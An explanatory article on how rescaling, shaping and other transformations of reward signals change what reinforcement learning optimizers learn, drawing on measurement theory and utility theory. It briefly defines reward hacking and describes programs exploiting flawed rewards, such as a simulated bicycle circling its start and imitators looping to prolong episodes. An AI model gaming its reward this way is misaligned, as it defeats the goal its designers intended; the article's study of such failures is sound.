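# Which transformations of a reward signal change what an optimizer learns

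## What does it mean for a reward to lie on a scale?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from a reward, which is a number that scores what it has just done. The reward might be the points won in a video game, the number of tests a piece of code passes, or the score one AI model gives another's answer. Designers usually change these numbers before the program learns from them. They rescale them, cap them, turn them into ranks or add several together, mostly to keep training stable. Whether the program still learns the same thing is partly a question about measurement. Measurement theory, which physicists and mathematicians began in the late nineteenth century and psychologists took up in the twentieth, distinguishes changes that preserve the information in a set of numbers from changes that lose some of it.

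Suppose a language model writes three answers to one question, A, B and C, and a grader scores them 1, 2 and 10. The conclusions we can draw from these scores depend on how the grader arrived at them. If the scores only rank the answers, we can conclude that C beats B and B beats A, but nothing more, and scores of 1, 9 and 10 would give the same ranking. If the scores behave like temperatures in degrees Celsius, we can also compare the gaps, and the step from B to C is eight times the step from A to B. Converting to Fahrenheit gives 33.8, 35.6 and 50, with gaps of 1.8 and 14.4, so the second gap is still eight times the first. But 50 is not ten times 33.8, so we can't conclude that C is ten times as good as A. That conclusion requires scores that behave like weights, because the ratio of two weights is the same in any unit. For example, 1 and 10 kilograms are about 2.2 and 22 pounds, and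 the ratio is ten in both units.

### Scale types and their admissible transformations

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined ordinal, interval and ratio scales, of which orders, temperatures and weights are respectively examples. He was replying to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and had not reached agreement. One member held that any law linking the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone said what it meant to add two sensations. Stevens defined measurement more broadly, as the assignment of numerals by a rule. Different rules produce different scales, and he distinguished the scales by how their numbers could change and still serve their purpose.

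An admissible transformation is a change of the numbers that keeps everything the scale should express. Each scale type has its own set.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | What carries meaning | Examples from Stevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Strictly monotone: if x < y, then f(x) < f(y) | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Positive affine: f(x) = ax + b, with a > 0 | Order and the relative size of differences | Celsius and Fahrenheit, calendar dates |
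| Ratio | Positive scaling: f(x) = ax, with a > 0 | Order, differences and ratios | Length, weight, periods of time |

(Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, for numerals that serve only as names, such as the numbers on football shirts.) Every positive scaling is also a positive affine transformation, with no constant added, and every positive affine transformation is also strictly monotone. So the fewer changes a scale admits, the more information its numbers carry. A change that is monotone but not strictly monotone can destroy even ordinal information. For example, capping all scores at 2 turns 1, 2 and 10 into 1, 2 and 2. No pair has swapped places, so the change is monotone, but the outcomes that scored 2 and 10 now tie.

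Stevens closes with a test that suits rewards fairly well. If the values serve their purpose just as well after we square or cube them, they were not on an interval scale to begin with.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963) formalized the scheme in *Basic Measurement Theory*. In their account, a scale consists of the objects and the relations among them, a system of numbers, and a map from the objects to the numbers. The set of all maps that would have served equally well determines the scale type, so nobody can infer the type from the numbers alone. A training log that contains 1, 2 and 10 looks the same whether the scores came from a ranking, a thermometer or a balance.

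### Which statements survive

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. The statement "today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's" is true if the two maximums are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit. In Celsius the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, so the ratio is 1.15 and the statement is false. Ratios of differences do not change between the two scales. If the maximums on three consecutive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

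Averages matter most for what follows because reinforcement learning uses them. On an interval scale, a comparison of two averages is meaningful, because replacing every score x by kx + l, with k positive, turns each average m into km + l, so the larger average stays larger. A comparison of sums may not be meaningful. With the scores above, A and B together are less than C (1 + 2 < 10). Adding 10 to every score makes this false (11 + 12 > 20), because the constant is added twice on the left and once on the right. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that no one can say in general whether a scale type permits addition, because it depends on the whole statement in which the addition occurs.

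On an ordinal scale, which of two models has the higher average score can depend on the numbers chosen. If answers A, B and C score 1, 2 and 10, a model that writes A half the time and C half the time averages (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, while a model that always writes B averages 2. Relabeling the scores as 1, 9 and 10 is a strictly monotone change, so it is admissible if the grader meant only an order. The first model still averages 5.5, but the second now averages 9, even though both models give the same answers as before. An order alone doesn't determine how B compares with an even chance of A or C. The theory of utility for gambles addresses that comparison.

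Relabellings milder than a jump from 2 to 9 occur in real data. In *The psychometric house-of-mirrors*, Carpentras and Quayle (2022) used a survey of more than 140,000 people with five questions on trust in science. They built one scale from the first three questions and another from the last three. People who scored 4 on the first scale averaged about 4 on the second, but those who scored 10 on the first averaged only 7 on the second. Both scales are reasonable measures of the same attitude, and someone comparing group averages has no obvious reason to prefer either.

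### The dispute over forbidden arithmetic

Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that remain valid under a scale's admissible transformations, so they should not average ordinal data. But he admitted that most scales in psychology are ordinal, and that averaging them anyway often "leads to fruitful results".

Many statisticians rejected the moral outright. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, collect the objections. The best known is a story Frederic Lord published in 1953, about a professor who sells football shirt numbers and faces a complaint that the freshmen got unusually low ones. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels. A statistician averages them anyway, tests the complaint, and remarks that "the numbers don't know where they came from". Velleman and Wilkinson add a case in which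 the scale type of a single number depended on the question being answered. At a reception, the hosts gave out raffle tickets in sequence at the door, and number 126 won. One guest checked whether her ticket matched, which treats 126 as a name. She then looked around the room and doubted that it held 126 people, which treats 126 as a count. One of the two authors, who held number 56, saw that he had arrived too early to win, which treats 126 as a place in an order.

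John Tukey objected that measurements with small calibration errors are not quite on an interval scale, but reducing them to ranks would discard most of their information. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the dispute to two ideas of what measuring is. On the representational view, numbers stand for relations that already exist among the objects, and any other numbers that represent those relations equally well are equally legitimate. On the operational view, the measuring procedure defines the quantity, so there are no underlying relations for a relabelling to preserve. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. Rizza (2025), in *Synthese*, still sees a need to clarify what measurement theory is and does.

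Both views can apply to rewards. If a designer wants a program only to score points in a game, the points define the goal and Hand's operational view fits. If the reward stands in for something else, such as the helpfulness of an answer, the representational view fits better, and the reward can diverge from the goal. A program can then score highly on the reward while doing badly at the goal, which is called reward hacking.

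The most useful objection here came from the social scientist Louis Guttman, whom Velleman and Wilkinson quote: "Permission is not required in data analysis. What is required is a loss function". On this view, an analyst should say what quantity to minimise and then minimise it. A reinforcement learning program works this way. It averages the scores it receives whether or not measurement theory permits averaging them, and it often learns something good. But the result depends on the spacing of the scores, which someone chose, perhaps without noticing. Velleman and Wilkinson recommend checking, after an analysis, whether the scale it relied on is plausible for the data. This demand is weaker than Stevens's and seems about right for rewards.

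### Rewards, policies and optimizers

The reward is the number given for one step or one answer. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game, often with later rewards discounted. A policy is the rule, or the trained model, that chooses actions or writes answers. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events and the policy's own random choices.

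That average requires more than a ranking. *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (2024) likens the usual reward to the cardinal utility of nineteenth-century economics, a quantity that could be measured in units and added up, and points out that people can often provide much less information than that. In chess, for example, a beginner can tell who won, but even a professional would struggle to put a number on the position at any one of a game's roughly 80 to 100 decision points.

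With language models an episode is usually a single answer to a prompt, so reward and return coincide. The reward often comes from a reward model, a separate model that developers train on human or AI judgments to score answers. The judgments typically say only which of two answers is better. To get from there to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference of two scores fixes the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. In the form that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives, for answers with scores r₁ and r₂:

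P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%. Because the probability depends only on the difference between scores, adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Suppes and Zinnes call this a difference scale, which has an arbitrary zero but a fixed unit.

Suppes and Zinnes point out that the formula is only one way to write the model. One can also give each answer a positive strength v, equal to e^r, and set the probability to v₁/(v₁ + v₂), which yields a ratio scale and exactly the same predictions. They see no objective reason to choose one form over the other except ease of computation, but the choice can change what an optimizer learns. Suppose answers A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 2 and 3. The steady model, which always writes B, averages 2 and beats the erratic model, which writes A and C equally often and averages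 1.5. When the scores are converted to strengths, they become 1, 7.4 and 20.1, and the erratic model wins by 10.5 to 7.4. People's comparisons can't show which ranking of the models is right, because both forms fit those comparisons equally well.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make a related point in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Bradley-Terry scores capture how reliably people choose one answer over another, which is different from how much the choice matters. In their example, nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the choice frequencies are almost equal, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements almost equal value.

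Developers rarely let the optimizer chase the reward without restraint. They usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from that of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The optimizer then maximises

expected reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Whitfill and Slocum note that this amounts to searching only among models within some distance of the starting one.

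Many optimizers also do not use the raw reward in their updates. They use an advantage, a signed weight that makes a sampled answer more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. As *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains, the advantage compares an answer's reward with the reward one would expect for that prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate the expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the mean of a group of sampled answers to the same prompt. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a recipe that *Think Twice* (2025) also follows:

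advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For scores of 1, 2 and 10, the advantages are about −0.83, −0.58 and 1.41, so an update makes A and B less likely and C more likely. The Fahrenheit versions of the scores give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the added constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor. Relabelling the scores as 1, 9 and 10 gives advantages of about −1.41, 0.58 and 0.83, so the update now makes B more likely. If the grader meant the scores only as a ranking, the choice between these two sets of numbers is arbitrary, yet it determines whether the update encourages or discourages B.

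Current practice rarely requires anyone to say which scale a number lies on. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes changing this across AI evaluation, and sorts common measurements by Stevens's types. A model's architecture is nominal and its leaderboard position is ordinal. An interval scale might come from item response theory, a method from psychological testing that infers ability from right and wrong answers. Training time, energy use and parameter count are ratio measurements. Perrier would also have every measurement reported with the objects measured, the numbers used, the map between them, and the transformations that preserve the measurement's information. The proposal is a sketch, and it lists serious obstacles. If one system beats another on some tasks and loses on others, no single order of capability exists, and a system that keeps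 learning may change while someone measures it.

Perrier's table has no row for rewards, and adding one is harder than it looks. The number of tests a program passes is a count, but as a measure of the program's quality it may only give a ranking. Marks out of five are weaker still. Whitfill and Slocum observe that a 1 is not meaningfully five times less good than a 5. An AI judge may introduce further errors of scale.

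### Best policy, policy ordering and the outcome of training

A transformation can change what a program learns in several senses. In the narrowest, it changes the best policy, the one with the highest expected return. In a broader sense, it changes the policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by expected return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, treats each as a separate standard for calling two rewards equivalent. In the example of the three answers, the best policy is to always write C, whether the scores are 1, 2 and 10 or 1, 9 and 10. But the relabelling puts the steady model above the erratic one, so the ordering changes. A positive affine change leaves the whole ordering as it was, as *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) notes. This certainly holds when every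 episode has the same length.

The ordering of policies below the best one also matters, because the best policy may be out of reach. The network may be too small to represent it, or a KL penalty may keep the search close to the starting model. The optimizer then has to choose among the policies that remain. *Characterizations of continuous adequate objective functions for ordinal or interval scaled data* (Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon, 2026) studies a general version of this problem. It calls an objective adequate if no admissible transformation of the data ever changes which candidate comes out best in any set of candidates. It proves that an objective is adequate exactly when admissible transformations preserve every strict comparison between two candidates. Because a set may contain only two candidates, keeping the same winner in every set requires preserving the full ordering.

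Even the full ordering does not settle what an actual training run reaches with limited steps or a penalty. Multiply every reward by 100. No two policies change places. With a KL penalty, though, the optimizer now maximises

100 × expected reward − β × KL = 100 × (expected reward − (β/100) × KL)

which is the old problem with a penalty one hundredth as strong, so training can carry the model much further from where it started. That is the result when the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the standard arrangement. GRPO usually keeps the penalty out of the reward and adds it to the training loss as a separate term. The factor of 100 then cancels when the optimizer divides by the standard deviation, the penalty keeps its old strength, and the run proceeds as if nobody had touched the rewards.

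## Which changes leave every ranking of policies intact?

Without the KL penalty, multiplying every reward by 100 is harmless to an optimizer that maximises expected return and can train for as long as it needs. Multiplying rewards by any positive constant multiplies every policy's expected return by the same factor, so the ranking of policies does not change. The constant must be the same everywhere, because doubling the rewards in only one half of a game can change which half is worth playing for.

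Additive changes need more care. Designers often add small rewards along the way to a goal, because a program that earns nothing until it succeeds has little to learn from. In a well-known early failure of this practice, called reward shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Every step earns −1, except the last step into the goal, which earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each of the earlier steps towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. Going forward and back again earns a net 1, so without discounting the program does better to repeat this forever than to finish.

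### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here the program takes action a in state s and arrives in state s'. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t. In the bicycle example, with γ = 1, the four positions could have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3, so going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus.

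The same cancellation happens over any episode. Say the episode visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and earns rewards r₀, r₁, …, r_(T−1). Its original return is G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1). The shaping term of step t, discounted by γ^t, comes to

γ^t × (γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)) = γ^(t+1)Φ(s_(t+1)) − γ^tΦ(s_t)

Adding these terms up over the episode gives

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γ^TΦ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)Φ(s_(T−1)))

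Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and the new return is

G' = G + γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term for the last state still depends on the policy's actions. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out that this term vanishes if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If episodes do end, the designer can remove the term by giving every final state a potential of zero. In either case, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking stays the same.

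Suppose γ is 0.9 and a three-step route passes through states with potentials 2, 5, 4 and 0, in that order. The shaping terms are 2.5, −1.4 and −4, and their discounted sum is 2.5 − 1.26 − 3.24 = −2. A route that goes straight from the first state to the last has a single shaping term, 0.9 × 0 − 2, which is also −2.

Shaping can still change how quickly a program learns. Klassen notes that if each state's potential equalled the best return obtainable from it, the best return under the new reward would be zero everywhere, and a program would only have to look one step ahead. Those values aren't known before training, but a rough guess can help. In one of the original experiments, a program crossed a grid in which each move succeeded about 80% of the time, and the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially cut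 learning time. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains part of the effect for learners that keep an estimate of the return from each action in each state. Such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or instead starts with estimates based on the potentials.

Ng and colleagues showed that no other added term has the same guarantee, because any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that the same is true even if the designer can rule out certain transitions in advance, as long as the program might be able to control which of the remaining transitions occurs.

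For a language model that writes one answer per prompt, the prompt is the starting state and the episode ends with the answer. Potential shaping then subtracts a constant from the reward of every answer to a given prompt, and the constant can differ between prompts. A reward model that scores all answers to legal questions 5 points too high therefore doesn't change the ranking of policies, because the language model's answers don't affect which prompts it receives. A scaling factor has to be the same for all prompts to preserve the ranking, so GRPO's division by each group's own spread needs separate treatment.

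### Redistribution over next states

Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for the first room and 0 for the second average 2, and so do rewards of 10 and −6. An optimizer that maximises expected return ranks all policies the same way under either scheme, although it may learn more slowly from the second because the rewards are noisier. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a change that preserves these averages S'-redistribution, where S' stands for the next state, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). The term also covers any change to the rewards for transitions that cannot happen.

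Potential shaping with a given discount factor is safe whatever the transition probabilities are, but redistribution is safe only for one set of them. If the action leads to the first room nine times out of ten, the first scheme averages 3.6 and the second 8.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that the discrepancy has no limit. A redistribution that is harmless in the old environment can produce any chosen average rewards in the new one for all the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ. This is a problem for developers who infer a reward in a simulator and then use it in the real world, because with many kinds of training data they can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by redistribution. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, since there is then nothing to redistribute.

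### The whole ordering or only the best policy

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a given environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. In measurement theory terms, these are the admissible transformations of a reward meant to express a policy ordering.

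A much larger set of changes preserves only the optimal policies. In Skalse and colleagues' description, each state s is assigned any number ψ(s), and the new rewards are set so that the reward plus γψ(s') averages exactly ψ(s) for every action that was optimal in s, and less for every other action. ψ(s) is then the best return from s, and the same actions achieve it. The other actions can fall short by any amount, so their order can change.

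Suppose reaching the exit of a maze earns 1, every other step earns 0 and γ is 0.99. The shortest route takes 10 steps and returns 0.91. A 12-step route with a slight detour returns 0.90, and standing still forever returns 0. If ψ is now set to zero everywhere, a step along a shortest route from the program's current position must earn 0, and every other step must earn something negative, for example −1,000 for turning into the detour and −0.001 for standing still. The shortest route is still the only optimal one, but taking the detour at the start now returns −1,000, while never moving returns −0.1.

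An optimizer that always finds the best policy would solve the maze under either reward. One that fails to find the shortest route, perhaps because it rarely tries the right first turn, would learn to take the detour under the first reward and to stand still under the second. This is why Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the entire ordering of policies. In the maze, the case for doing so seems stronger than that, because the two rewards agree on nothing useful except which policy is best.

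### When adding a constant changes the order

Skalse and Abate count adding a constant c to every reward as a special case of potential shaping. If every state has the potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ), the shaping term γΦ − Φ equals c at every step. This works if episodes never end, but most do, and training code normally stops adding up rewards at that point, so the reward is implicitly zero from then on. The final state must also have a potential of zero for the last term of the telescoping sum to vanish, and it doesn't if every state has the same nonzero potential.

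Suppose route A ends after one step with a reward of 3, and route B lasts five steps with a reward of 0.5 each, for a return of 2.5 without discounting. Adding 1 to every step's reward raises A's return to 4 and B's to 7.5, so B now ranks above A.

| | Steps | Original return | After adding 1 per step | After adding c per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 + c |
| Route B | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 + 5c |

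Any constant above 0.125 puts B ahead. In general, a constant of c per step adds c times the expected number of steps to a policy's expected return. This term cancels out of every comparison only if all policies take the same number of steps on average. Otherwise, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

The zero point of a per-step reward therefore matters when behaviour controls the length of an episode, because the program receives zero after it finishes. In Stevens's terms, the reward behaves like an interval scale if all episodes have the same length, and otherwise more like a ratio scale, whose zero is fixed. If a language model receives one reward for a finished answer, adding a constant to that reward does not change the ranking of policies, because the constant is added only once however long the answer is. Adding a positive constant for every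 word would favour longer answers.

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a program learns from an expert's demonstrations, with no hand-written reward. A classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the program's reward increases with D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rank single steps in the same order, but they have opposite effects on episode length. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) points out that the positive formula encourages the program to loop near the expert's path without finishing the task, while the negative one encourages it to end the episode early.

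In their smallest example, the expert moves from a first position to a second and then to a goal. An imitator that returns to the first position once before finishing takes four steps. With a fully trained discriminator, the step from the first position to the second earns 0.30, the step into the goal earns 0.48 (both in base-10 logarithms), and the step back, which the expert never takes, earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the imitator's has 1.06. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the first step earned less than about 2% of what the last step earns.

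Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the tendency to linger "survival bias" and show that a perfect discriminator doesn't remove it. Suppose every expert action earns R and every other action earns 0. The program can copy the expert up to the last step and then alternate between wrong and right actions instead of finishing. It gives up R now but earns R every second step, starting with the next one. Those later rewards are together worth γ/(1 − γ²) times the R it gave up. Lingering is therefore worth more than finishing if γ is above 0.618, and about 50 times as much at a typical value of 0.99.

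In the same paper's tests on small grid worlds, programs with the positive reward failed to complete their tasks. The negative reward appeared to work better, but the program still learned to complete the simpler tasks when the researchers fixed D at 0.5, which made the penalty the same at every step and removed the influence of the demonstrations. The program was only trying to end the episode to avoid further penalties. Where an episode could also end in failure, for example by opening the wrong one of four doors, programs with the negative reward settled on poor policies.

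Kostrikov and colleagues propose replacing the implicit zero reward after an episode ends with a learned reward for having finished. Jena and colleagues object that this doesn't distinguish success from other endings, and in their tests it also led to poor policies where episodes could end in failure. They prefer log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, and prove that with a perfect discriminator it creates no bias toward prolonging episodes or ending them early. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the program's clumsy steps, so most rewards under this formula are negative and the program learns to end episodes early. The proof doesn't cover that phase. The right zero depends on what finishing is worth compared with continuing, and a formula that scores single steps doesn't include that information.

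### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Few learned rewards match the intended one exactly, so researchers also want to measure how far apart two rewards are. A better distance than the size of the raw difference first removes any differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. The raw difference is a poor measure because a reward R and its multiple 100R can be very far apart, although they rank all policies alike. It also puts 0.001R and −0.001R very close together, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

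Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such distance in 2020, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It replaces each reward with a standard version, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give as

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S' and actions A. Roughly, the formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s'. Any potential shaping cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over random transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores positive scaling, so R and 100R have distance 0, while R and −R have distance 1.

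EPIC samples states regardless of which transitions are possible, so it can compare rewards without any information about the environment, but impossible transitions affect the result. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which Wulfe and colleagues published in 2022, uses the environment's transition probabilities when it averages. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect it. In their example, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the program does, and two rewards are zero on every transition in the cycle but differ elsewhere. Every policy gets zero reward under both, but the DARD distance between them is not zero.

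STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also removes redistribution. One standard version in the family takes any fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and computes

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

Here V(s) is the expected return of π from state s, and the average is over the next states S' that action a leads to. The result measures how much better or worse action a is than what π does on average in that state. STARC then divides each standardised reward by its size, which removes scaling, and measures the distance between the two rescaled rewards. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

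The main criticism of EPIC is that it can put two rewards close together even when optimizing one does badly under the other. Suppose someone trains on reward 2 while reward 1 is the true goal. Their regret is the expected return they lose under reward 1 by moving to a policy with at least as high a return under reward 2. EPIC does limit this regret, but the limit is proportional to the size of reward 1 over all transitions. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should instead be compared with the gap between the best and worst policies under reward 1, which can be tiny when the reward itself is huge. In a game where policies differ by at most one point but impossible moves carry rewards in the thousands, two rewards could agree on the impossible moves and disagree completely on the one point. EPIC would put them close together because they correlate almost perfectly, yet optimizing one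 could lose the full point under the other.

The STARC distance provably limits regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. There is also a proven lower bound on regret, so when the distance is large, some change of policy that doesn't lower return under one reward lowers it substantially under the other. EPIC has no such lower bound, because it can give a positive distance to two rewards that order policies identically in every environment. This criticism comes partly from Gleave, who co-authored both papers. Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on the environment. Two rewards at distance zero in a simulator may differ by a redistribution of reward across next states that matters in the real world, so the distance has to be computed with the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used.

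The practical gain from STARC is moderate. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and the regret between optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same measure of size. They also tried STARC on a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where the distance can only be estimated from samples. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. This is the expected order, so in such an environment the estimates can show which of several rewards is closest to the intended one, but not whether it is close.

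## Is it enough to preserve the order of outcomes?

Order is enough if the program makes a single choice and knows what reward each option will bring. If the rewards are 4, 5 and 9, it chooses the option worth 9. It would choose the same option if a designer replaced the rewards with their square roots (2, about 2.24 and 3) or with any other numbers in the same order. In most reinforcement learning problems, however, outcomes depend partly on chance or rewards add up over many steps, and either makes the spacing of the numbers matter.

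### Choices between gambles

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a safe policy that always earns 5 with a risky one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky policy averages 5.5, so an optimizer that maximises expected return prefers it. If each reward is replaced by its square root, the safe policy earns 2.24 and the risky one averages (3.32 + 0)/2 = 1.66. The optimizer now prefers the safe policy, even though the order of the outcomes is unchanged.

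In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what information settles such choices. They started from a person's preferences between gambles and assumed four axioms, on which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, later built a theory of reward:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
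- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: in that case, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

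We can find these numbers by comparing gambles. In the opening example, C is the best of the three answers and A is the worst. We can give A any number and C any larger one, say 1 and 10. We then find the probability p for which a gamble that gives C with probability p, and otherwise A, is exactly as good as getting B for certain. The utility of B is 1 + 9p, so B scores 2 if p is 1/9 and 9 if p is 8/9. Both scores fit the ranking of the answers, but a person with definite preferences between gambles has only one such p.

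Only the two starting numbers were arbitrary, so any other utilities for the same preferences are these multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Utility is therefore measured on an interval scale. Abel and Ho conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) that a value such as 4.3 has no meaning apart from the preferences it helps to represent.

A reward that ranks outcomes correctly can still be dangerous if the gaps between them are wrong. Any sensible reward for a self-driving car ranks a safe arrival above staying parked and a crash below both, but the gaps determine how much risk of a crash the car should accept to arrive. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 review by Knox and colleagues of published rewards for driving. Knox and colleagues estimate that, even under the most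 risk-averse of these rewards, driving would score higher than staying parked for a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds do.

Taking the square root is a mistake if 11, 5 and 0 were already utilities, because they then included the designer's attitude to risk, which the root distorts. If they were amounts of money, the root may bring the reward closer to what the designer wants. Skalse and Abate point out that most people would take a sure $900,000 over an even chance of $2 million. Economists model this risk aversion with a concave function of the amount, in which each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. The square root, the logarithm and the exponential utility 1 − e^(−λx) for positive λ are all concave.

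Not everyone accepts the four axioms as a standard for goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) notes that completeness excludes values that can't be compared, and some philosophers believe happiness and justice are such values. Independence rules out a pattern of caution that the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people prefer a certain prize to a larger but slightly riskier one, then switch to the larger prize when the same chance of winning nothing is added to both options.

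The independence axiom also seems to conflict with entropy bonuses, which designers often add to a reward to make a program vary its actions. The bonus makes choosing at random between two equally good actions better than always choosing the same one, but under the axiom a mixture can't be better than both of its parts. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids the conflict by applying the axiom to chance events in the environment but not to the program's own randomness. The axiom must be restricted in the same way for the KL penalty, which also depends on the program's own probabilities.

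### Sums over time

When rewards are added together, the spacing between them matters even if nothing happens by chance. One reward of 9 beats two rewards of 4, which total 8. If the designer takes the square root of every reward, the single reward is worth 3 and the pair is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so the pair wins. Taking the square root after adding would have kept the original order, because the roots of 9 and 8 are 3 and about 2.83.

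A designer can apply the same function to each reward, to the return, or to the expected return. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy orderings that 17 ways of specifying a goal can produce, and it treats functions of the return and functions of the expected return as separate families. The table shows the effect of applying the square root in each place, where E is the average over chance.

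| Root of | Objective | One 9 against two 4s | Sure 5 against 11 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | E[sum of r] | 9 > 8 | 5 < 5.5 |
| Each reward | E[sum of √r] | 3 < 4 | 2.24 > 1.66 |
| The return | E[√(sum of r)] | 3 > 2.83 | 2.24 > 1.66 |
| The expected return | √E[sum of r] | 3 > 2.83 | 2.24 < 2.35 |

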